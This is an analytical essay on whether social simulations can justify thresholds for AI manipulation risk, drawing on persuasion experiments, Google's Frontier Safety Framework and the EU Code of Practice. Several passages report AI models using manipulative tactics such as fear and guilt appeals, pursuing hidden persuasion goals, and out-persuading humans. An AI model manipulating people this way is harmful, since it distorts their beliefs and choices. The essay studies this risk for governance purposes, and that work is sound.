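# Whether social simulations can justify AI risk thresholds

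## What a social simulation computes and how it could inform a threshold

A social simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people interact, and researchers run it to see what happens to the whole population. Social scientists have used such models for more than fifty years to study residential segregation, epidemics and the spread of opinions. Some now build them with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

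A newer idea is to use these simulations in AI policy. Some AI developers and regulators set thresholds for large-scale manipulation, which they treat as a severe risk. In large-scale manipulation, an AI system changes the beliefs or behaviour of very many people by unfair means. A risk threshold is the level of expected harm (probability and severity together) above which they judge the risk unacceptable. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or not deploying the model. Both depend on assumptions about how a persuasive model would affect a society, which nobody can observe before the model is released.

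Researchers now measure persuasion in single conversations on a large scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. This is strong evidence about conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues add that nobody can translate it into "net societal impact" without knowing whether, for whom and how often AI persuasion displaces persuasion people would have encountered anyway.

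Other work has the same gap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google DeepMind model on 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. They kept the possible harm to each participant small, mainly for ethical reasons, but also because minor harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society. Their experiment cannot show how it adds up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed opinions in 82 to 99 percent of test dialogues, and it links high success rates to "substantial risks of societal-level manipulation". That may be right, but a success rate doesn't measure how many people will have such a dialogue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited systematic evidence from outside the laboratory that AI manipulation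 is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. One reason it gives is that distributing content often costs more than producing it.

A simulation is one way to estimate effects on a society from evidence about conversations. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, say they built theirs because experiments on whole societies are impractical for ethical and logistical reasons. The obvious alternative is expert judgement, which Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argues is also modelling. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is, on his account, running a model whose assumptions are hidden and untested. A committee that picks a threshold by discussion is relying on a model of this kind. When a model is written down, other people can read its assumptions, change them and see what follows. That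 seems to be a good reason to build one, but not a reason to believe its output, and a precise-looking number can make a bad assumption harder to notice.

### Simulated people

An agent-based model is a social simulation in which each simulated person, or agent, follows stated rules. To simulate an influence campaign, the modeller might give every agent a belief, a list of contacts and two rules. An agent that sees a campaign post adopts its message with some probability, and passes the post on to each contact with some other probability. The computer applies these rules step by step, and the modeller counts how many agents hold each belief at the end. Because each step involves chance, the modeller runs the program many times and looks at the spread of results. The total can differ greatly from what one would predict from the average agent. In threshold models like those the sociologist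 Mark Granovetter described in 1978, each person joins a movement once a certain number of others, the person's threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, each person who joins brings in the next, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the movement would stop at one member, although the average threshold would hardly change.

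Language-model agents are simulated people whose words and choices come from a large language model instead of fixed rules. The modeller writes a description of each person, including age, values and memories. At each step, the program gives the language model this description and whatever the person has just seen, then uses the model's reply as the person's next action, such as a post, a reply or a vote. Puelma Touzel and colleagues set up 20 or 100 such agents in a fictitious town, gave them accounts on a working social media server, and had them choose between two candidates for mayor. Unlike a rule with a fixed probability, these agents can respond to the content of a message. But nobody has written down the rule by which an agent changes its mind, and the agents may vary less than real people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes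 a tendency towards an "average persona".

Both kinds of simulation produce a record of the simulated population. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the program stores each agent's belief in a single proposition as a number between 0 and 1 for every round. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate whole influence campaigns and record who saw which message, along with changes in "configured belief variables", which the modellers defined themselves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the typical study changes something about the simulated platform and measures the effect on the population over many runs.

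The mock election is an example of such a comparison. In the control run, one candidate, Bradley, started ahead and lost his lead over a simulated day. Puelma Touzel and colleagues then turned one voter into a covert campaigner for his opponent. In the town of 20, Bradley's lead had almost gone after five half-hour steps. In the town of 100, the campaigner made little difference, and they suggest that the number of manipulators must grow with the population to have the same effect. They appear to have made only one run per setting, so chance could explain a good part of these results. They also warn that simulations reflect reality imperfectly and need support from theory and real-world evidence. The amount and kind of support needed depend on how the model will be used.

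### What a model can be good for

Epstein lists sixteen uses for a model besides prediction, among them explaining, guiding data collection, bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges and discovering new questions. The purposes that matter most for thresholds are prediction, explanation, exploration and illustration. Modellers have to meet a different standard for each.

A model predicts if it reliably anticipates a well-defined fact that the modeller does not yet know, closely enough to be useful. Matching data the modeller already has, even data set aside for testing, is not enough, because anyone who sees a poor match can adjust the model. A model explains an observed outcome if its mechanisms lead to that outcome step by step. This shows that the mechanisms could have produced the outcome, though other mechanisms might have done so too. Exploration means working out how a set of mechanisms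 behaves across many settings, without yet making any claim about the world.

Illustration is the most modest of the four, since it needs only one clear case. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard example around 1970. In his model, households that want only about 30 percent of their neighbours to be from their own group still end up in sharply divided districts. This refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but Schelling did not show what had caused the segregation in Chicago, which may well have been strong prejudice.

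A model that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will happen. Conversely, physicists could predict how a gas expands when heated long before they could explain it by the motion of molecules. People build social models by adjusting them until they reproduce a known case. This also fits the models to details of that case that would not recur, so a model that explains one case can fail to predict the next.

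Illustrations can mislead more badly, because they are vivid and their makers have tested them least. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used a simple model of the world economy to show how delayed feedbacks could lead to population collapse. The report said that its curves were not exact predictions, but also that the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, without making clear what use. Many readers took the curves for forecasts and criticised them as such. Readers could easily take a simulated influence campaign that changes many minds for a forecast too.

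Modellers disagree about how much weight prediction should have in social simulation. Wu and colleagues hold that simulations serve social science by uncovering patterns and generating hypotheses, and that neither prediction nor the faithful copying of a real society should be the main goal. Epstein sees no reason to rule out ever predicting large-scale outcomes, particularly statistical regularities such as the distribution of epidemic sizes. His view is the relevant one for thresholds, because a regulator could manage with knowing how often campaigns of a given size would occur, without knowing which campaign will succeed. Predicting these frequencies is easier than forecasting single events, but the modeller still has to demonstrate it on cases that nobody knew when building the model.

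### The spread example

A small model makes it easier to see where a threshold would come from. Suppose that someone uses an AI system to spread a false belief, and that a regulator wants to know how many lasting changes of belief the campaign will cause. Call this number Y:

Y = S × m × p × d

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
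|---|---|---|
| S | First exposures: the times that the campaign itself puts its message before someone | 1,000,000 |
| m | Total exposures per first exposure, including those that come from people passing the message on | 2 to 10 |
| p | Chance that an exposure changes a belief | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| d | Share of the changes that last | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The multiplier m depends on R, the average number of further exposures that each exposure causes. (Epidemiologists use the same letter for the number of people whom one infected person infects.) One first exposure causes R more, and each of those causes another R, which makes R² at the next stage. The total is m = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. The same increase in R raises m more when R is closer to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 takes m from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes m from 5 to 10. Once R reaches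 1, the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. A real campaign would then spread until it ran out of people to reach.

In the middle case, R = 0.8, p = 0.05 and d = 0.2. The million first exposures lead to 5 million exposures in total, which change 250,000 beliefs, and 50,000 of those changes last. Y is 2,000 with every term at the low end of its range and 500,000 with every term at the high end. If the regulator will accept at most 50,000 lasting changes, the harm limit lies inside this range, and modest revisions to the middle case can move Y above or below it. Y is 40,000 with R = 0.75 and about 67,000 with R = 0.85.

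Existing experiments provide better evidence about d than about p. The best evidence on d comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or roughly 14 percent of its original size. That would put d near the bottom of its range, although the fraction of an average effect that remains is not the same as the share of people whose minds stayed changed. The same trials are a poor guide to p because they measured average shifts on a scale after paid participants had a conversation of about 15 minutes, whereas a campaign post may get a few seconds of attention. There may not be a single value of p, since Akbulut and colleagues found different results for public policy, finance and health, and for different countries.

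Persuasion trials provide little evidence about S and m, which may matter more than p. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Deriving m from p would mean assuming that people pass on whatever has convinced them, and the evidence for this is weak. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants talked with an AI system that argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The change in their belief correlated only moderately with the change in what they said they would share (r between 0.34 and 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A message can therefore convince many people but be shared by few, or the reverse.

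The formula is much cruder than a real simulation. Everyone has the same p, a person who changes their mind twice counts as two changes, and R stays constant even as the message runs out of new readers. A modeller could remove these simplifications by using an agent-based model or language-model agents, and m, p and d would then result from the agents' behaviour. But the modeller would have to supply other inputs instead, such as who knows whom and how readily each person shares, and someone would still have to compare one total with one limit at the end.

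### Four uses of the output

If a simulation produced the ranges above, a developer or regulator could use them to set a threshold, conclude that a model is below one, rank safeguards, or find risks to study. Some of these uses require a much more accurate simulation than others.

Setting a threshold is the most demanding use of a simulation. A developer can estimate p before release, at least roughly, so the threshold could be the value of p at which Y reaches 50,000, which is 50,000 / (S × m × d). With m = 10 and d = 0.5, that value is 0.01, so the developer would have to act if a model changes one mind in a hundred exposures. With m = 2 and d = 0.1, it is 0.25, or one mind in four exposures. The simulation provides no basis for choosing between these values. To defend a particular threshold, the developer needs a point forecast (a single predicted value) or at least a far narrower range.

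Judging a model to be below a threshold requires less, because an upper bound is enough. Here the limit of 50,000 is already in place, and the developer argues that a particular model cannot reach it. If p is 0.02 in testing, Y could be as high as 100,000 and the argument fails. If p is 0.005, Y is at most 25,000 and the argument succeeds for every value of m and d in the table. The argument then depends entirely on whether the table's ranges are wide enough. If R were 0.95 in some online community, m would be 20 and Y could reach 50,000. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer, and wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold means releasing one that should have been withheld.

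A scenario ranking orders scenarios or safeguards by simulated outcome, without any claim about how large those outcomes would be. In the spread example, a safeguard that halves p always halves Y, so it ranks above one that cuts d by a quarter whether Y is 2,000 or 500,000. A regulator who can afford only one of them could use the ranking to choose. But the ranking is still a prediction that the safeguards would come out in the same order in the real world, and modellers can get that order wrong.

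Exploration or even a good illustration may be enough to find risks to study. Someone who tries different values of R in the spread example sees how fast m climbs above 0.8, and may decide to fund a study of how often people pass on messages written by AI. The mock election suggests another research question, whether a campaign needs more accounts in proportion to its audience. If the simulation misleads researchers, they may lose only the money spent on a study that finds nothing. Leaving out a mechanism is a more serious error, because the simulation then gives nobody a reason to look for it.

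## How developers and regulators set thresholds for manipulation risk

AI developers base their thresholds mostly on what a model can do. Expected harm would be a more direct measure, since thresholds are meant to limit harm, and other industries use it routinely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

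Both examples combine a severity with a probability. The limit in the spread example, 50,000 lasting changes of belief, is only a severity. To make it a full risk threshold, the regulator would have to add a probability, for instance by requiring that no more than one campaign in a hundred exceed 50,000.

A capability threshold doesn't require these estimates, because the developer can test a model's abilities before release. But ability is an imperfect proxy for harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

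### From a harm limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a limit on how likely a given level of harm may be. The company then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities and other risk factors to harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would cross that limit. The company can then make most decisions by testing capabilities. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

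The spread example is a small risk model of this kind, in which p is the capability. With a million first exposures, the threshold for p is 0.05 / (m × d), and the table lists it for low, middle and high values of m and d.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| m = 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| m = 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

The highest threshold is 25 times the lowest. The example assumes that p lies between 0.01 and 0.10 for real models, so a threshold of 0.01 would require more safeguards for every model in that range, while a threshold of 0.25 would require them for none. A developer could therefore choose either outcome just by picking values of m and d that nobody can show to be wrong.

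Better evidence would narrow the range. If d were 0.14, the share of the average effect that remained in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the threshold would lie between about 0.04 and 0.18. The remaining uncertainty would come entirely from m, which persuasion trials do not measure. To estimate m, a developer would need a social simulation or data on how real messages spread.

Adding a probability makes the task harder. Suppose d is 0.2 and only one campaign in a hundred may exceed 50,000 lasting changes. The developer then has to know the value of m that only one campaign in a hundred exceeds. If that value is 10 (R = 0.9), the threshold for p is 0.025, and if it is 20 (R = 0.95), the threshold is 0.0125. The threshold depends on the few campaigns that spread furthest, so a good estimate of the typical campaign doesn't help much, and a modeller will usually have the least data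 about those few.

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds for AI is that risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, if it has good reason to distrust them. This seems sensible while estimates are poor, but it lets the company judge whether its own reasons are good enough.

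The wide range in the table could still be useful in this weaker role. UK nuclear regulators set two risk limits and expect operators whose risk falls between them to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could likewise set limits at p = 0.01, below which Y stays under 50,000 for every combination in the table, and p = 0.25, above which Y always exceeds 50,000. Developers of models that fall between the limits would have to add safeguards or find out more about m and d. But nearly every model would fall there, so the regulator would learn little about which models to worry about.

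Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and an uncertain method makes this easier. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into steps and giving each to different assessors. In the spread example, one group would estimate m and another d, ideally without knowing which values would allow the release.

Even a perfect simulation would not determine how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulatory limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Those limits all count deaths, but manipulation has no such common unit. Counting the people who hold a false belief would not be enough, since 50,000 people misled about a vaccine is presumably worse than 50,000 misled about a celebrity.

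### Google's harmful manipulation level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a capability threshold for manipulation. It is one of several "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory, describes research on manipulation as nascent and says it may change the level substantially.

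The definition combines a capability with an expected harm. Google derives its levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. This resembles the procedure Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that the framework gives no figure for "severe scale" and does not describe the paths for manipulation. An outsider cannot repeat the derivation or identify its assumptions about society.

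If a model reaches the level, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. An internal governance body must also accept the remaining risk before external deployment. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable. The release decision therefore depends mostly on the tests that show whether a model has reached the level.

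When Google assesses the remaining risk, it may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related incidents have happened and what other public models can do. It plans to combine test results with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters". In the spread example, these parameters would be S, m and d, so experts would estimate values that a simulation might otherwise provide. Taking other public models into account can lower the risk estimate, because releasing one more similar model adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count models that competitors have yet to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

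Google also recommends a level of protection against theft that developers should give each kind of model. For manipulation it recommends "security level 2+", which covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, it recommends level 4. Manipulation gets the lower level because, Google says, the harm would develop more slowly and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable, so security measures that greatly slow innovation are harder to justify.

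These are claims about a society, and Google cites no model, study or simulation for them. They may be correct, but in the spread example much depends on how strong the social defences are. If warnings and fact-checks reduced R from 0.8 to 0.5, Y would fall from 50,000 to 20,000 in the middle case. If they reduced R only to 0.75, Y would still be 40,000. A simulation couldn't show which reduction is realistic without data on real defences, though it could show how effective the defences would have to be.

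### The evidence from persuasion experiments

Google DeepMind's evidence about manipulation comes from experiments with real people. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that the evaluations described by Akbulut and colleagues are the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. She adds that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

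Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate. Afterwards they measured changes in belief and asked participants to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus. Participants did not know until the end that the petitions and investments were fictitious.

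In the policy studies, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to and in 8.8 percent otherwise. Yet the two conditions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Developers can easily count manipulative tactics before release, but the count is evidently a poor substitute for measuring p.

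The results also varied by topic and country. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons.

The studies also leave out the kind of campaign described in the spread example. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model's attempts to influence the person it was talking to, and excluded the use of AI to write material for other influence campaigns. Google's manipulation level likewise concerns interactions with the model, so on a literal reading, a model could stay below that level while someone uses it to write posts that millions of people pass on.

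King writes that the researchers "simulated misuse", meaning that they instructed the model to manipulate real participants. The team also generated some dialogues with artificial participants. Akbulut and colleagues report that the model used manipulative tactics more often in these than with real people, probably because the artificial participants behaved differently. This small result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace human subjects with language-model agents.

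The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a number that looks more like p. Among people who at first opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. The 48 percent figure is well above every threshold in the table, so a regulator who took it as p would have to restrict current systems even under the most lenient threshold.

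That would be a mistake, because the figure describes a long conversation and includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. It still allows a rough calculation. If 48 percent of opponents change their minds, 14 percent of those changes last, and nobody passes the message on, then 50,000 lasting changes require about 740,000 conversations. The crucial question is whether a campaign could persuade that many opponents to talk to an AI system for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such conversations are hard to bring about outside a paid survey, and that platforms' identity checks may stop an AI system from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

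Persuasiveness also depends on how the developer sets up the product. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to messages of human length at human writing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. So the same model could fall on either side of a threshold depending on how long and how fast its replies can be. These limits would not constrain someone who stole the model, so a developer should probably test without them as well.

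The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues raises a different problem for the spread example. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants were offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Measured by d, almost nothing lasted, but the charity kept the money. If the aim had been fraud, the harm would have been complete after one conversation, and a threshold based on lasting changes of belief would not cover it.

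### The EU Code of Practice

Some developers have no threshold for manipulation in their own policies. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

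In 2025, however, both companies signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to address manipulation. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is harmful manipulation, defined as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large population or a few people who make important decisions.

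A population simulation could help with only part of this definition. The spread example counts the people whose minds are changed (Y), which makes sense for a campaign aimed at a large population. But if someone uses an AI system to mislead a finance minister, the harm may be enormous even if Y is 1.

Under Measures 3.1 to 3.5, signatories analyse each risk in several steps. They gather background information (from research literature, incident records and expert interviews, for example), test the model, map the paths to harm, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. The European Commission lists "simulations" as an example of a test method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps human users, but it probably means simulated tasks or users more than simulated societies. A population simulation would fit better in the mapping and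 estimation steps, but signatories do not have to use one. Their estimate can be qualitative, so a developer could describe the risk as "moderate" without giving a value for Y.

Measure 4.1 covers the thresholds, which the European Commission calls systemic risk tiers. Signatories must define the tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers are unsuitable, signatories may use other criteria for some risks, but not for manipulation. A developer could therefore use a risk estimate from a simulation to support a tier but not to replace it, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

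Signatories must also explain how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. They probably could not do this for manipulation without assuming something about S, m and d. The European Commission lists a model's number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment as possible sources of risk.

Scientific standards are stricter for tests of the AI model than for estimates of its effect on society. Under Appendix 3, the tests must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test setting, and external validity means they are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside it. A developer can help to show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. The European Commission requires only "state-of-the-art" methods for mapping the paths to harm and estimating the risk.

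This looks like a gap, because a developer could use an advanced simulation to estimate the harm from a campaign without having to show that simulated people respond as real people do. Documenting the differences would not be enough. If a developer reported that its simulated people vary less than real people, a regulator would still not know whether Y is too high or too low. Engineering and medical regulators ask for more, starting with the exact question the model is meant to answer.

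The obligation to include a safety margin may partly compensate for this. The margin has to reflect the limitations of the assessment, and the European Commission gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example. The Commission does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose that a developer derives a threshold of 0.05 from the middle values of m and d and decides to act at half that level, 0.025. This margin is enough if m turns out to be 10 instead of 5. But neither m nor d has been measured, and the margin can be too small if both are underestimated. If d is also 0.5 instead of 0.2, the developer should have acted at 0.01.

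Monitoring after release could provide some of the missing measurements. The European Commission's suggested methods include collecting reports of misuse and watching public forums and social media for patterns of use. A developer that did this systematically might learn how many people real campaigns reach and how often those people pass the messages on. This information would come too late for the first release, but the developer could use it to correct the threshold for the next model.

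## How well simulated populations have been validated

Validation means testing a model against data that the modeller did not use to build it, to see whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. Researchers can test a simulated population at four levels, from single answers to the behaviour of the whole population.

| Level | What researchers compare with real people | Related part of the spread example |
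|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Average answers to a question, or the average effect of a message | p |
| Individual people | Each simulated person's answers, and how much people differ from one another | How p and d vary between people |
| Interactions | How people reply to, imitate and share with one another | R |
| Population outcomes | How far and how fast a message spreads, and how many people end up believing it | m and Y |

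A simulation that is accurate at one level can be wrong at another. Suppose that half of all real people accept a message, and half of the simulated people do too. The average is correct, but the wrong simulated people may have accepted the message. If they are mostly young, while the real believers are mostly old and share more posts, the simulation will underestimate how far the message spreads. Simulated people may also match their real counterparts when answering a questionnaire alone, but copy one another far too readily in a group. Small errors in how people interact can also cause large errors in the total. If R is really 0.8 and the simulation overestimates it by 10 percent, m rises from 5 to 8.3 and Y is 67 percent too high, whereas overestimating p by 10 percent makes Y only 10 percent too high.

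A simulation that fails at the individual level does not always fail at the population level, either. Wu and colleagues point to a 1987 model by Craig Reynolds in which simulated birds produce complex flocking by each following only three simple rules. Evidence about individuals therefore cannot settle whether a simulated population behaves like a real one, so researchers have to check the population itself.

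### Survey answers and experimental effects

The best results so far are for single responses. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how Americans would respond in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies appeared, so it cannot have memorised those results. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of 476 effects and reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4's predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

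A correlation of 0.85 is impressive. It means that the predictions account for about 72 percent of the variation between effects. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, put the share at 91 percent after adjusting for measurement error. But a correlation shows only that larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation at 0.85, so a simulation could score this well and still greatly overstate the effects. If a developer took p from such a simulation and p was twice its true value, Y would also be twice its true value.

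Anthis and colleagues also cite the strongest result at the level of individual people. Researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The resulting agents predicted each person's survey answers 85 percent as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if someone repeats 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, their agent would get about 68 percent right. The test is demanding because it compares each agent with a particular person. But it only tests what people answer when asked, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that matching people's answers does not show that a model can predict how a message changes people.

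Further training on human data seems to improve accuracy. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies new to the best model, its predictions matched human responses 36 percent better. Anthis and colleagues add that most researchers have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. Newer models may also do better, but companies train their models to be helpful and agreeable, which may make them poor at imitating, for example, a stubborn voter.

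Results are weaker for some of the subjects that matter most here. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested their method on 276 field experiments, which study behaviour in everyday settings. The method predicted the outcomes with 78 percent accuracy, but it had much more trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which influence campaigns often exploit.

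Anthis and colleagues believe researchers can overcome the remaining problems, but for now they recommend simulations mainly for pilot and exploratory studies. In such studies, they write, "surfacing interesting possibilities can be more important than avoiding false positives". A developer who wants to show that a model is below a risk threshold has different priorities, because overlooking a danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

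### Too little variety, or the wrong average

The "average persona" that Wu and colleagues describe arises because training rewards language models for producing likely text, so common views displace rare ones. Wu and colleagues recommend checking whether a simulated population's average behaviour is right (its mean) and whether its members differ from one another as much as they should (its variance).

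In two games, language models' choices varied less than people's. In the first, each player guesses a number and tries to hit two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's typical guess was about right, and its guesses had peaks at 33, 50 and 66, as human guesses do, but it chose other numbers much less often than people. In the second game, which Anthis and colleagues describe, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets 20 extra for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. Humans spread their choices widely, with a median of 17, while language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, so their typical choice was also too high.

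According to Wu and colleagues, a simulation that lacks only variety may still show qualitative patterns, such as whether a population splits into camps. Its exact proportions are unreliable, and the paths of single agents mean little. If its average is also wrong, researchers may learn nothing about real societies from it.

Setting a threshold depends on proportions, and the spread example shows how a simulation with too little variety can distort them. Suppose a campaign divides its million first exposures equally between two separate communities. People in one share little (R = 0.6, so m = 2.5), and people in the other share a lot (R = 0.9, so m = 10). The average m is 6.25, so with p = 0.05 and d = 0.2 the campaign causes 62,500 lasting changes, which exceeds the limit of 50,000. If a simulation uses the correct average R of 0.75 for everyone, m is 4 and the simulated campaign causes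 40,000 lasting changes, which is below the limit.

Researchers often don't check whether simulated populations vary as much as human ones. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of human data. All fourteen checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variety in the simulation than among humans. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions for which variety matters greatly, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of these checked both mean and variance. Eighteen of the 21 claimed no more than qualitative patterns, so a developer who used the same kind of simulation to set a numerical risk threshold would be claiming more than researchers usually do.

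Giving each agent a detailed description does not reliably solve the problem. One well-known study gave GPT-3 the profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and reproduced many of the links between their backgrounds and their views. Wu and colleagues contrast this with later work on ChatGPT, where the average answers were close to those of a large American election survey but varied less than the real ones. Statistical analysis of the simulated answers sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from the same analysis of the real answers.

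Validation may not carry over from one language model to another. In one study of repeated games where players can cooperate or cheat, Meta's Llama 2 was more forgiving than humans, while Llama 3 was much more exploitative. A developer who replaced the language model in a validated simulation would therefore have to test the simulation again.

### Believable conversations and realistic populations

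When simulated people interact, researchers have much less human data to compare them with. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers deal with this. They found 209 papers in a database search in March 2025, added others from reference lists, and removed those that did not fit. The remaining 35 were all about interacting language-model agents meant to behave like people. One person classified the papers, and no one else checked the judgements.

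Of the 35 studies, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessments, and 15 of those used nothing else. Some later writers describe the 22 as relying on "believability", meaning that judges found the agents convincing. But the original category also includes studies whose results resembled a well-known social pattern, without a numerical comparison. In one of them, agents stayed at home during a simulated epidemic, much as people did during COVID-19. Judgements by humans or language models were a main method in only 12 studies, and comparison with human data was a main method in another 12. So the record is somewhat better than those later writers imply, but most studies still lacked a firm test.

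Believability is weak evidence even about conversations, because untrained people are bad at telling AI text from human text. Computer analysis shows that language models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the agents instead of people, which is circular. Resemblance to known patterns can also mislead. In one simulation, false political news spread faster than other false news, as it does in published studies. But the language model was probably trained on those studies, so it may have reproduced the finding without simulating its cause.

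Larooij and Törnberg argue that researchers should test the specific behavior they are using a simulation to study. If they are studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users, they should check whether simulated users share posts, respond to what they see and form connections as real users do. A realistic writing style is weak evidence that the simulation gets these behaviors right. In the spread example, researchers would need to test R and p directly.

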